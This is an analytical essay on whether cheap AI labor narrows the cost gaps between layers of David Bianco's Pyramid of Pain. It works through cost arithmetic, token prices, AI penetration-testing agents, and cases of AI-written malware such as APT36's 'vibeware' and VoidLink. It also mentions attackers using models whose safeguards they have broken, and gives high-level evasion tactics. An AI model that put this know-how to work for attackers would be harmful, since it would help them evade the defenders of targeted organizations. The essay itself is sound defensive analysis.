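# Does AI erase the cost differences in the Pyramid of Pain?

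## The Pyramid of Pain and the argument that AI flattens it

The Pyramid of Pain ranks the clues that defenders of computer networks use to recognize an attacker. The security researcher David Bianco published it on his blog on March 1, 2013. He ordered the clues by how hard each kind is for an attacker to replace once defenders start to block it. File fingerprints are near the bottom, because an attacker can change one in moments, and ways of operating are at the top. Defenders usually conclude that they should try to detect behavior, since that kind of detection should still work after the attacker has replaced every file and address from the last intrusion. Cheap AI labor puts that advice in doubt. If behavior was hard to change because changing it took skilled human work, and software can now do much of that work, behavior may no longer be a much better target for detection than a file.

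Such a clue is called an "indicator". Bianco's examples in *On the Misuse of Indicators* (2013) range from a single domain name to a combination of actions that form a recognizable behavior. He distinguished detection indicators, which help show whether an attack is happening, from attribution indicators, which help show who is behind it. An indicator can be useful for one purpose but not the other. For example, one Chinese domain service hosted so many attackers that traffic to it was a strong sign of an attack but almost no help in identifying the attacker. The pyramid is about detection, but some of the evidence on AI is relevant only to attribution.

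When defenders block an indicator, the attacker loses the use of whatever it matches. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document from the internet standards body IETF, describes how defenders load indicators into firewalls and into monitoring software on individual computers. These tools search traffic and files for a match, then raise an alert or cut the connection. The attacker must then find a replacement before the operation can continue, and the money, time or work this takes is the "pain" in the Pyramid of Pain.

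Bianco's model depends on defenders responding to an indicator quickly enough to stop the attacker from using it while the attack is still going on. An indicator in an unread report does not hinder the attacker, whichever layer it belongs to. Speed was therefore part of the model in 2013, well before people worried about attackers working at the pace of software.

Bianco wrote the post in response to a report that the security company Mandiant published on February 18, 2013. In it, Mandiant profiled a Chinese espionage group that it called APT1 and others called Comment Crew. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, often a state.) Most of the public argument was over Mandiant's conclusion that APT1 was a unit of the Chinese army. Bianco was more interested in the technical appendices and how defenders used them. He wrote that almost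 no one was using the indicators effectively. Defenders passed around the long list of domain names but paid little attention to an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools.

APT1's response supports him, at least for the indicators that are easy to change. After Mandiant published over 3,000 of them, the group stopped using most of the exposed infrastructure within about three months, according to *Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026). The group was also called Comment Crew, after its habit of hiding commands to infected machines in the comments of web pages. *Adversary Brains* rates that habit as harder to change, but cites the pyramid itself as support. The case therefore shows how fast an attacker can drop domains and addresses, but not how hard it would have been to change the habit.

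### The layers from bottom to top

In January 2014, Bianco added a new lowest layer, which holds hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's entire content, and it serves as the file's fingerprint. A defender might block a piece of malware by its hash. The match is about as accurate as a match can be, but changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and Bianco doubted that many hashes were worth tracking.

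IP addresses, such as that of the server an attacker uses to control infected machines, are one level above hashes. Any reasonably advanced attacker can switch addresses at will, and one who works through an anonymizing network such as Tor may change them without noticing. Domain names, such as one chosen to resemble the target's own, are one step higher. Someone has to register the name, pay for it (possibly with stolen money) and host it, and according to Bianco a new name could take a day or two to become visible across the internet. Lax registrars kept even this effort and expense small.

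Bianco thought attackers begin to suffer when defenders act on the middle layer, network and host artifacts. An artifact is a distinctive trace an attacker leaves in network traffic or on a machine. His example is a scanning tool that gets its User-Agent, the line of text by which a program identifies itself to a website, wrong by one space or semicolon. Once defenders block every request with that flaw, the attacker has to work out how they detected the tool and then fix it. The fix may be trivial, but finding the flaw still takes someone's time.

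The next level is tools, the software attackers bring with them, such as a password cracker or a backdoor. Attackers lose a tool when defenders can recognize it in so many ways that patching it is no longer worth the effort. The attackers then have to find or write a replacement and learn to use it well.

Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, are at the top. One example in the post is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen scrambled form of a password without ever learning the password. A defender who can spot this in Windows logs will spot it whichever tool the intruder uses. Bianco placed TTPs at the top because losing them forces attackers to learn new behaviors, the most time-consuming thing he could think of. If defenders can spot and respond to many of an attacker's behaviors at once, the attacker can give up or start from scratch.

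The three terms in "TTPs" describe an attack at different levels of detail. MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, started this public catalog of tactics and techniques in 2013 and bases it mainly on published reports of real attacks. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the terms using an example of credential theft. A tactic is the attacker's goal, in this case to obtain login credentials. A technique is the general method, such as dumping the credentials stored on a computer. A procedure is one attacker's specific way of carrying out the technique, such as using PowerShell, a scripting tool included with Windows, to read the memory of the process that handles logins.

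Some of these levels are harder to change than others. An attacker can replace PowerShell with another program and keep the same technique, but one who can no longer steal credentials at all has to replan the intrusion. Bianco used a single layer for everything from "spearphishing" (deceptive email aimed at chosen people) to spearphishing with one particular kind of malicious attachment. A claim that AI makes TTPs easy to change can therefore be true of procedures but false of techniques.

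Behavioral detection looks for what an attacker does, regardless of which files or addresses the attacker uses. Its drawback is false positives, which are alerts set off by harmless activity. A good hash produces almost none, but indicators higher in the pyramid also match ordinary software and staff activity. For example, either an intruder or the help desk may be using a remote administration program. Paine and colleagues therefore label the pyramid with three quantities. The attacker's pain rises toward the top, while the indicator's fragility and precision both fall. They add that research has not yet established the exact trade-off among the three.

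The upper layers also demand more of the defender. Paine and colleagues write that tools and TTPs take intensive effort to diagnose, and that detections at the top need better-trained analysts. Their count of the January 2023 holdings of AlienVault, an open sharing community, gives some idea of the difference: about 5.5 million file hashes, some 27,000 malware families and 631 groups, each defined by a combination of TTPs. (Domain names, at almost 65 million, are an exception.) In a second post of March 2013, Bianco explained why the effort is still worthwhile. Gaining the ability to detect at the TTP level takes substantial resources, but each later detection takes little more, while the attacker has to develop new TTPs every time. This asymmetry makes the top layer especially valuable, and the argument about AI casts doubt on it.

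Bianco ranked the levels of the pyramid but did not quantify the differences between them. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) roughly estimates that attackers need under an hour to get around a hash, a day or two for an IP address, and possibly months for a detection built on TTPs. The paper gives these estimates as background, and the one for IP addresses is hard to reconcile with Bianco's view that attackers can change addresses without slowing down. Still, the estimates convey the size of the gap that practitioners have in mind. The cost gradient is the rise in the attacker's cost of change from the bottom of the pyramid to the top.

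### The argument and the reply

The case that AI flattens the pyramid has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing an indicator takes skilled work at every layer, and most of all at the top.
2. AI makes skilled work cheap.
3. Therefore the top layer becomes cheap to change as well, and behavioral detection loses its special value.

The claim that AI flattens the pyramid is about the ratio between the costs of its layers. If AI made every change ten times cheaper, a new technique would still cost as many times more than a new hash as it does now. AI flattens the pyramid only if it shrinks that ratio, which depends on how much of the cost at each layer was skilled work before AI (its labor share).

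General support for the second premise is easy to find. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes a gap between what people know how to do and what they are able to do, which has been changing for decades and which AI is changing faster. The Hacker News' *The Importance of Behavioral Analytics in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to the higher levels of the pyramid. It says that malware can now adapt its behavior to its surroundings with little or no manual effort, and that criminals can use AI to keep their activity within the limits set by many monitoring rules. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* comes closest to making the whole argument. It says that attackers can change tools, set up infrastructure and adopt new techniques very quickly, then recommends techniques and behaviors as the most durable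 things to detect. None of the three measures how hard it now is for attackers to change techniques.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes nearer to the pyramid's top layer. It gave AI agents the ATT&CK profiles of five state-linked groups and set them against AI defenders on two simulated networks. The attackers broke into the enterprise network in all ten runs, and 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. On the military network, the defenders won or held out in all ten runs. The paper concludes that the barrier to operating like a state group collapses. *Two Dudes and a GPU*, an essay on the same change, argues that analysts can now infer less from techniques about who is attacking and more about what is cheaply available.

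Both works are mainly about attribution, and their results don't carry over easily to detection. An agent that can copy a documented group's techniques makes it harder to tell who is attacking. But defenders have already catalogued those techniques, and a rule that catches credential dumping works equally well against the real group and the imitation. To support the flattening argument, an experiment would have to block a technique and record how long an agent takes to find another that works. The agents in *Synthetic APTs* faced live defenders, but the study scored them on how well they matched a profile, how far they got and how soon the defenders noticed them.

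The reply has the same form as the argument:

1. Detecting a changed behavior is skilled work too.
2. AI makes that work cheap as well.
3. Therefore defenders catch up with new behavior faster, just as attackers produce it faster, and the top layer keeps its value.

The first premise is hardly in dispute, given what Paine and colleagues report about the effort and training the upper layers require. The third step depends on two intervals. Retooling time is how long an attacker needs to replace an indicator defenders have learned to detect, and detection time is how long defenders need to recognize the replacement and deploy a working detection. Suppose retooling takes 60 days and detection takes ten. The attacker then operates unseen for ten days out of every 70. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the attacker operates unseen for one day out of every seven, the same share. The reply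 fails if AI speeds up retooling much more than detection, or if a single unseen day is now enough for the attack to succeed.

The evidence for the reply's second premise is weaker than people's confidence in it. Evron proposes a system in which language models turn written threat reports into structures that software can test against incoming data, with each clue weighted by its rarity in the defender's own traffic. This is work for skilled analysts, and the reply depends on AI taking it over. But Evron gives no detection rate or false-positive rate on real data. Green (2026), in *The Pyramid of Pain in the AI era*, reports that an AI pipeline tripled the monthly output of new detections at Push Security, a company that sells browser-based detection and for which Green writes. That figure measures output rather than attacks caught, and Green does not say how many false positives came with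 it. Bianco himself, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, still considers the pyramid a valid framework but expects attackers to have the advantage in the short and medium term.

Many practitioners hold a view between these two, in which AI strips the lower layers of their value and so makes the top matter more. Green, who gives the fullest version, argues that domains and addresses have become disposable and that the tools layer is weakening because criminals use AI to copy and modify one another's phishing kits, with new variants every week, but that techniques keep their value. Green's example is device code phishing, which tricks a person into approving the attacker's access on a genuine sign-in page. The company tracks more than 18 kits that do this, and however much their web pages differ, each has to request a code, get the victim to enter it and collect the resulting access.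 TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a security director at the data company Cribl, extends the argument to data theft in general. It says AI makes attacks easier to vary, but a thief still has to get in, gain privileges and move the data out.

If that is right, the pyramid's cost gradient is getting steeper, because cost has fallen at the bottom and stayed the same at the top. The figures cited for this view do not establish it. Push Security's *How AI broke the Pyramid of Pain* reports that roughly 89 percent of phishing domains are active for less than two days, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Green also concedes that the bottom of the pyramid was crumbling before AI.

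Green's argument is weaker at the top of the pyramid, where it holds that techniques are durable partly because inventing one still takes human creativity. An attacker whose technique no longer works can instead adopt an existing one that this particular defender does not yet watch for. Such adoption seems to be getting faster. According to Green, ConsentFix, which tricks victims into handing over access to their Microsoft accounts, went from a Russian state group to a criminal toolkit in six weeks, while two earlier techniques each took about a year.

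## When cheaper labor does and does not flatten the gradient

ConsentFix passed from spies to criminals in six weeks, which shows how fast it spread but not whether a new technique has become cheaper relative to a new domain name. The gradient flattens only if the ratio between those two costs shrinks. Writers on AI and the pyramid tend to conflate three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false: every change is getting cheaper for the attacker, the cost ratio between higher and lower layers is shrinking, and attackers now change their behavior faster than defenders can learn to detect the new behavior.

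Virtualization Review says that AI speeds up even changes of technique, and that techniques are still the most durable target. These points are compatible if costs are falling by roughly the same factor at every layer, but would be hard to reconcile if the cost ratio between layers had collapsed. Push Security says that techniques change slowest of all, but that order can hold even as the gaps between layers narrow.

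The claims also matter for different decisions. A fall in all costs can bring in attackers who could not previously afford to keep going. A gang that could not spend $60,000 on a new technique, for example, may well be able to spend $6,000. A defender deciding where to put the next week of work needs the ratio between costs, because it shows how much more trouble a behavioral detection causes attackers than another blocked domain. Attackers' costs alone cannot show whether attackers will outrun detection, because that depends partly on how fast defenders work.

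### Labor and everything else

Replacing an indicator takes skilled work, but it usually takes other things too. The attacker may have to buy something, such as a server or a domain registration, or wait for something to take effect. Some changes also need live testing, in which the attacker finds out whether the replacement gets past real defenses. If the labor share is s, and AI makes skilled work k times cheaper and leaves everything else alone, then:

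new cost = old cost × (1 − s + s/k)

The term 1 − s is the share of the original cost that AI does not reduce, and s/k is the labor cost that remains. If labor is 90 percent of the cost (s = 0.9) and AI makes it 10 times cheaper (k = 10), the total falls to 19 percent of the original, and it would still be 10 percent if labor were free.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms automate, has a cost function of the same general shape. For any division of work between people and AI, the cost is a fixed term for the steps people still do by hand, plus terms that shrink as AI improves. A firm switches to whichever division is cheapest at the time, so the benefit of better AI does not taper off smoothly and can jump when a new division becomes the cheapest. An attacker's labor costs could behave the same way. Work that only a person can do belongs with "everything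 else" until AI can do it, and then its cost may drop abruptly.

When labor gets cheaper, the cost ratio between an upper and a lower layer changes by a factor equal to the upper layer's multiplier divided by the lower layer's. If both layers have the same k and the same labor share, their multipliers are equal and the ratio doesn't change, however cheap labor becomes. If only k is the same, the ratio shrinks only when the upper layer has the larger labor share.

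The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Replacement | Labor | Other costs | Total before AI | Labor share | Total with k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | $50 | $10 | $60 | 83% | $11 |
| Tool | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 | 95% | $1,400 |
| Technique | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 83% | $11,000 |

Cheaper labor makes all three replacements much less expensive. A technique still costs 1,000 times as much as a domain, because labor makes up the same share of both costs. A tool falls from 350 times the cost of a domain to about 127 times, so the gradient between those two layers flattens. The gradient between tools and techniques steepens, because a technique used to cost about three times as much as a tool and now costs almost eight times as much.

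The result is just as sensitive to the bottom layer as to the top. If we swap the two domain figures, a new domain takes $10 of labor and $50 of everything else. It still costs $60 before AI, but AI lowers that only to $50.20. A technique, at $11,000, costs 219 times as much as a domain instead of 1,000 times. The gradient has flattened, although the figures for techniques haven't changed.

### What is known about the labor shares

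Attackers do not publish what their operations cost, and defenders see little of how they work. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that even proving an attacker used AI is hard, because the assistance often leaves no trace in the data defenders collect. The closest thing to figures for the whole pyramid is the list of replacement times in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, a paper mainly about writing detection plans automatically.

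| Layer | Estimated time to replace | Bianco's description of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Under an hour | Alter any part of the file |
| IP addresses | 24 to 48 hours | Very little effort |
| Domain names | Minutes | Register, pay and host; up to a day or two to become visible |
| Network artifacts | Days | Find out what gave the tool away, then fix it |
| Host artifacts | Days to weeks | The same |
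| Tools | Weeks | Find or write a new tool and learn to use it |
| TTPs | Months | Learn new behaviors |

These times are assumed rather than measured, and they rank domains as faster to replace than IP addresses, which reverses Bianco's order. Bianco's original post gives a time only for domains. The estimates also combine work and waiting, so they alone can't show what share of the time is labor. "Months" for a new set of TTPs could mean months of skilled labor, which AI might shorten a great deal, or a few weeks of labor and a long wait for a chance to try the result.

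Bianco's descriptions give a rough idea of the shares. In *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), he pointed out that an attacker can rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and get thousands of throwaway IP addresses. Replacing an address this way takes hardly any skill. Domains had also become much easier to replace before today's AI. In a 2019 study, Spamhaus, which tracks spam and related crime, found criminals repeatedly registering hundreds or thousands of domains through registrars' bulk services. If automation had already removed most of the labor at the bottom of the pyramid, AI can save little more there.

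Tools look quite different, because every cost Bianco listed for losing one is labor. The amounts vary widely. *Offensive tool determination strategy R.I.D.D.L.E. + (C)* (2025), which proposes a way to score attack tools, uses cost bands from under €1,000 to over €1 million. These bands are a scoring scale, not observed prices, and the paper gives no labor share because it treats buying a tool and producing one as a single cost. Still, the labor share probably rises from domains to tools, and if so, AI does flatten that part of the pyramid.

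Labor's share of the cost is much harder to guess for techniques. Learning a new behavior is labor, which suggests that the share is high and that AI would flatten the gradient all the way to the top. But a new technique may also require access, equipment or trials against live defenses that a new tool doesn't. In the invented example, those extras cost $10,000, which is enough to keep techniques as far above domains in cost as before. If they cost only $1,000, AI would cut the technique's cost to $2,000, and its ratio to the cost of a domain would fall from 850 to about 182.

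### The price of AI labor

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text usually no longer than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter of those prices for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more cyber-capable Mythos 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

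Criminals may not be able to buy these models' full capabilities at the list price. Anthropic routes many cybersecurity requests to less capable models unless the customer has passed a verification program. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber under a trusted-access scheme, at twice the price of the ordinary GPT-6 Astra. But Bianco notes that attackers can use models without safety training, or models whose safeguards they have broken.

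Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on standard tests. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by a factor of three to 18, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. So a job that AI can already do soon becomes cheap, but one that only the newest model can do may start out expensive. If changing a technique is harder than changing the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid, the savings would reach the top later.

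Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives about the same rate, with the example of a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. It adds that tests may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate large ones, since such models seem more brittle in other uses. A comparison in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fits that warning. GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the flagship of eleven weeks earlier, and beat it on nine of 23 tests. But on recall from long texts, Luna scored 41 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent, a weakness in Luna that could matter in a long intrusion.

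How falling prices affect an attacker depends on what the attack earns. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack. In May 2025, the paper judged several AI-run attacks too expensive to be worth running widely. Using a language model to examine 200 little-used browser extensions cost $270 and found three serious vulnerabilities, each in an extension with fewer than 1,000 users. Searching half a million emails for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with a language model and $1.50 with conventional software, although the language model found about twice as many passwords.

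Those verdicts go out of date quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 at its launch, and better at spotting passwords. If the price of a given level of ability has kept falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the $270 search would have cost between $9 and $24 a year and a half later. The cost of human labor would not have fallen with it, because people had to check all 54 of the model's reports of vulnerable extensions by hand, and only 19 were correct.

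The cost of a job depends on how many tokens it uses as well as on the price per token. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), on AI in software development, reports that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. Failed attempts also add to the cost. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tested agents on hacking exercises, a successful run with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5 cost $0.15 on average and a failed one $0.51. The averages imply that about two thirds of runs succeeded, so each success cost about $0.40 including failures.

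The best direct evidence on k comes from penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses.

- Dunsin and Ghanem (2026), in *PentestChain*, cite an earlier estimate for a GPT-4 agent that exploited known vulnerabilities at $3.52 a run, about 2.8 times cheaper than human labor.
- *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) measured $18.21 an hour for one version of an agent system called ARTEMIS. Over a working year that is $37,876, against $125,034 for a human tester, which gives a k of 3.3. Another version found a similar number of vulnerabilities but cost $59 an hour, or almost as much as the human.
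- *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) spent $112 on a practice network and estimated that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for the same coverage, so k is between 10 and 21.

The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The highest figure also comes from a deliberately vulnerable network and relies on an estimated human cost, and the paper calls the comparison illustrative. An hour of an agent's work also differs from an hour of a person's. When the best human testers found a weakness, they tended to build on it, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it at once, and in one case it missed a more serious flaw because it moved on too quickly.

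In the invented example, a k of about 3 would barely flatten the gradient, since a tool would still cost 288 times as much as a domain, down from 350. A k of 10 would lower the ratio to 200, and a k of 21 would lower it to 158. None of the studies measured the cost of replacing an indicator that defenders had blocked, so it is uncertain which k applies to the pyramid.

AI's cost advantage could be smaller on long tasks, and developing a new technique takes longer than setting up a new domain. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raises the possibility that the cost of an agent's work climbs as agents take on longer tasks. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reaches the opposite conclusion. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labor. The length of tasks models could complete still doubled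 about every three months when spending was capped at one thirty-second of the human cost.

If Redwood Research is right and its result applies to attacks, a single k is a fair simplification. If Ord's worry is justified, the gradient could get steeper even where the labor shares are equal. Suppose AI makes the work on a domain 50 times cheaper but the work on a technique only five times cheaper. In the example, the technique would then cost $20,000 and the domain $11, raising the ratio from 1,000 to about 1,800.

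### Whether AI can reduce the other costs

Once k is large, further falls in the price of AI hardly matter. The technique in the example costs $11,000 at a k of 50 and would cost $10,000 if labor were free. The gradient then depends almost entirely on purchases, waiting and live testing, some of which AI may also reduce.

When attackers buy a ready-made tool, part of the price pays for its developer's labor. A developer who uses AI can sell for less, and a buyer who uses AI may be able to write the tool instead. Treating the whole price as a non-labor cost would therefore understate what AI can save. Registration fees and rented servers are less likely to get cheaper in this way. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, expects attackers who build infrastructure with agents to rely on cloud services, which have their own costs. He also expects that people will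 still have to replace, reconfigure and check most infrastructure that defenders have exposed. He gives no measurements for either, and the need for human attention could vanish quickly as agents improve.

AI cannot make a new domain visible across the internet any sooner, but an attacker can avoid the delay by preparing replacements in advance. Someone who registers hundreds of domains at once has spares ready before defenders block the first. Cheap labor could make spares affordable higher in the pyramid, where keeping an extra tool used to mean paying for weeks of development that might never be needed. The attacker would spend more in total but lose less time after each detection.

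Live testing is partly labor, and agents can make many attempts for little money. Bianco argues that an attacker can succeed even if the AI fails 95 percent of the time, because each further attempt costs next to nothing. But he also argues that exposure is irreversible, because once defenders have identified a tool or technique, they can share what they know and block it everywhere. Failed attempts are therefore cheap only while nobody notices them, and one that reveals a technique can cost the attacker everything spent on developing it. This risk is greatest at the top of the pyramid, where attackers have the most to lose. AI can lower the risk indirectly by making a replacement cheaper, but only to the extent that the replacement's cost is labor.

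Defenders can also raise these costs. Bianco recommends decoys such as fake servers and accounts, reasoning that agents are thorough enough to try them and may lack a person's instinct for suspicion. At the $18 an hour measured for ARTEMIS, three hours wasted on a fake server would cost the attacker about $55. The bigger setback for the attacker is that using the decoy sets off an alert, which defenders have little reason to mistake for ordinary activity.

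## Hashes, addresses, domains, artifacts and tools

Attackers had automated most of the work of changing hashes, IP addresses and domains long before AI could do it, so AI had little labor left to save. Replacing artifacts and tools takes mostly skilled work, so if AI is narrowing the differences between any layers of the pyramid, the change should appear there first.

### The three lowest layers

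Hashes were already easy to replace when Bianco added them to the pyramid in 2014. Malware developers commonly use a "builder", a program that produces copies of the same malware with different settings and internal names, so each copy has its own hash. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* calls this standard practice. Addresses and domains were not much harder to replace, because attackers could rent botnets and register domains in bulk.

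AI adds variety to the code itself. Copies from one builder share most of their code, so antivirus software can often match them all with a single signature, a pattern it looks for inside the file, even though every hash is different. A model can write each copy from scratch. The security company Huntress recovered an example from an intrusion on June 3, 2026, a network-mapping script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Signature-based antivirus is ineffective against a one-off script like this, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The attacker used ordinary methods for the rest of the intrusion, logging in with stolen credentials and taking the data out with legitimate cloud tools.

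Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that 39 percent of the AI-assisted malware samples it collected had no detections from signature-based antivirus at the time of collection. New malware written by people also gets past signatures, so the figure alone does not show how much AI contributed.

Phishing is changing in a similar way. Push Security reports that attackers generate new page structures and scripts on demand, which defeats signatures that recognize a phishing kit by its code. It also reports that roughly 89 percent of phishing domains are active for less than two days. That figure comes from its own threat hunting, which draws on 15 million browser events a day from about a million installations of its product. The dataset is large, but the company published the figure to advertise a webinar, and it sells browser-based detection as an alternative to blocklists, which the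 figure makes look obsolete.

The figure is hard to interpret because Push Security gives neither dates nor a definition of "active". This is a bigger problem than the company's commercial interest, which does not make the figure wrong. A domain may be counted as inactive because the attacker dropped it, a hosting company took it down, or none of Push Security's customers visited it again. The figure also counts domains rather than victims, so the 11 percent that last longer could account for a large share of the stolen passwords.

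Blocking can still help when a domain lasts only two days, but delays make it less effective. If a phishing domain is active for 40 hours, a blocklist that adds it after four hours covers 90 percent of its life, while one that takes 36 hours covers only 10 percent.

However good AI becomes, an attacker who replaces a domain or an address still has to pay for registration and a server, and a new domain still starts with no reputation. Many filters distrust it for that reason alone. Attackers can avoid this by using legitimate platforms that already have a good reputation, and Push Security lists ChatGPT, Google Sites and GitHub Pages among those they abuse. Defenders can hardly block those domains outright, but the platform can close the attacker's account, and the attacker then has to open another.

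Opening accounts is becoming less laborious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automatically register accounts with AI companies and move from one free trial to the next. It also reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini model to speed up development of software that manages a network of relay devices, which hide where an attack comes from. The software supports mobile routers, and Google infers that the group uses SIM cards to obtain addresses that look like those of private homes. AI reduced the programming work, but the group would still need a device and a mobile connection for each address.

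AI has therefore changed the cost of hashes, addresses and domains very little, so almost any saving on artifacts or tools reduces their cost relative to these three bottom layers.

### What lists of known-bad indicators still do well

Blocklists work whenever attackers reuse something, and they reuse a great deal. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an installer that posed as a recipe-finding application called Recipe Lister. The same file turned up at more than 50 organizations and set off over 9,600 alerts. It was signed with a genuine certificate, so it did not look suspicious at first. The company's software flagged the file because the signer was unusual and the contents looked packed or encrypted. An automated cloud analysis then classified it as malware and triggered the block.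 Defenders can apply such a verdict to every other copy of the same file with almost no extra work. The attackers also lost the certificate, which has since been revoked.

Even a group that constantly writes new malware may keep using old files. APT36, an espionage group that uses AI-written tools, was still using a program that researchers knew from its earlier campaigns. Another of its tools had not changed significantly from the version that the security company Zscaler had already described.

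Lists also help defenders investigate past activity. A domain that was active for a day and a half is no longer worth blocking a month later, but a defender can search old network logs to see whether anyone in the organization visited it. This works however quickly attackers replace their domains, as long as the logs go back far enough.

### APT36 and "vibeware"

The fullest account of a group that uses AI to produce tools in bulk is *APT36*, by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, from the security company Bitdefender. It studies the malware of APT36, also called Transparent Tribe, a Pakistan-based group that spies mainly on the Indian government and its embassies. The group also targets the Afghan government and several private businesses. The researchers call the malware "vibeware", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software from loose instructions.

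APT36 used to rely on ready-made attack frameworks such as Cobalt Strike and Havoc, but it now produces new variants of its own malware every day. Many are in Nim, Zig or Crystal, programming languages that few developers know, and others are in Rust, Go or C#. Moving to an unfamiliar language used to take a developer significant time and effort. A model can now translate an existing program into a new language. The group's ZigShell backdoor appears to be an example, a direct copy in Zig of its earlier Crystal backdoor, CrystalShell.

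Most of the victims that Bitdefender identified had several implants (programs that give an attacker continuing access to a machine) at once. Each implant was written in a different programming language and communicated in a different way, so an attacker who lost one could use another. Several received commands through accounts on everyday services, including Slack, Discord and Google Sheets. Schipor and colleagues argue that models are particularly good at writing code for such services because the services publish so much documentation and so many examples.

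Much of the code was bad. One program stole passwords from browsers but couldn't send them anywhere, because its developers had left a placeholder instead of their server's address. CrystalShell had a command for checking whether an infected machine was still online, but the command reset the record it was supposed to check, so it always reported that the machine was online. It also had a table for tracking every infected machine, but no code to add the other machines' details. A loader called ZigLoader, apparently still a trial version, only opened the Windows calculator.

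The group did not depend on any of this working, because it still deployed Havoc and Cobalt Strike alongside the new malware. It started Havoc with Warcode, a loader already in use before the campaign. People also still ran the intrusions, typing commands to explore networks, collect files and send them out. Some of the commands were misspelled or malformed.

Schipor and colleagues draw several conclusions from this, and some have better support than others.

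| Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|
| Project data from AI-assisted code editors, and emoji in the programs' text | AI helped to write the malware |
| Typing errors in the commands | People ran the intrusions by hand |
| Old loader and familiar frameworks next to the new malware | The group keeps proven tools as a fallback |
| Familiar mix of tools, including Warcode | The group is APT36 (medium confidence) |
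| Many variants, rare languages and several implants per victim | The group wants to exhaust defenders with volume and escape detection tuned to common languages |

The first two inferences are close to certain. The last concerns the group's intentions, and the same facts have other explanations. A developer trying out a new way of working would also produce many variants in many languages and keep the old tools running.

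It is also unclear how well the rare languages worked. Schipor and colleagues write that many security products lack established behavioral signatures for Crystal and Zig, and that a group can reset the baseline for detection by adopting them. Yet they also call the change a "technical regression", aimed at a kind of detection that modern products have moved beyond. They reason that a program in any language is still detectable when it tampers with another process or contacts a cloud service. Both statements can be true if the languages evade only detections that depend on how a program was built. But Bitdefender sells behavioral detection, and it reports no detection rates that would show how well the languages worked.

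The case shows that a mid-level state group can now treat its tools as disposable. How much work each tool takes is unknown, because there is no count of the hours spent on a variant before or after the group adopted AI. Bitdefender also did not observe the group losing a tool to defenders and replacing it, which is the situation the pyramid describes.

### Other AI-written malware

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gives the only development time among the cases here. The security company describes a framework for controlling hacked machines, with a number of advanced features, that a single developer probably built with an AI coding assistant. The earliest planning document is dated November 27, 2025, and by December 4 the framework was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point learned this only because the developer had left the source code and planning documents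 on an exposed server.

The documents set out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and the project was described in its source code as a 30-week effort. A model wrote that plan, so the weeks in it are a model's guess at how long human teams would take, and they don't establish that AI made the work 20 or 30 times faster. The developer also started from a small existing codebase, which the AI later rewrote, and kept adding components after the first week. Check Point repeated the process with the same software and the leaked specifications, and a model quickly produced code similar to the original. This confirms that the coding could go fast, though someone had already done the design. The developer still had to test and integrate the code and refine the specifications.

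Check Point does not report what the AI cost. Assuming ten tokens a line and a price of $40 per million output tokens, generating 88,000 lines once would cost about $35. The real bill would be higher because an agent reads and rewrites its code many times. Even a hundred times as much would be $3,500, which is little for software that would once have taken a team months.

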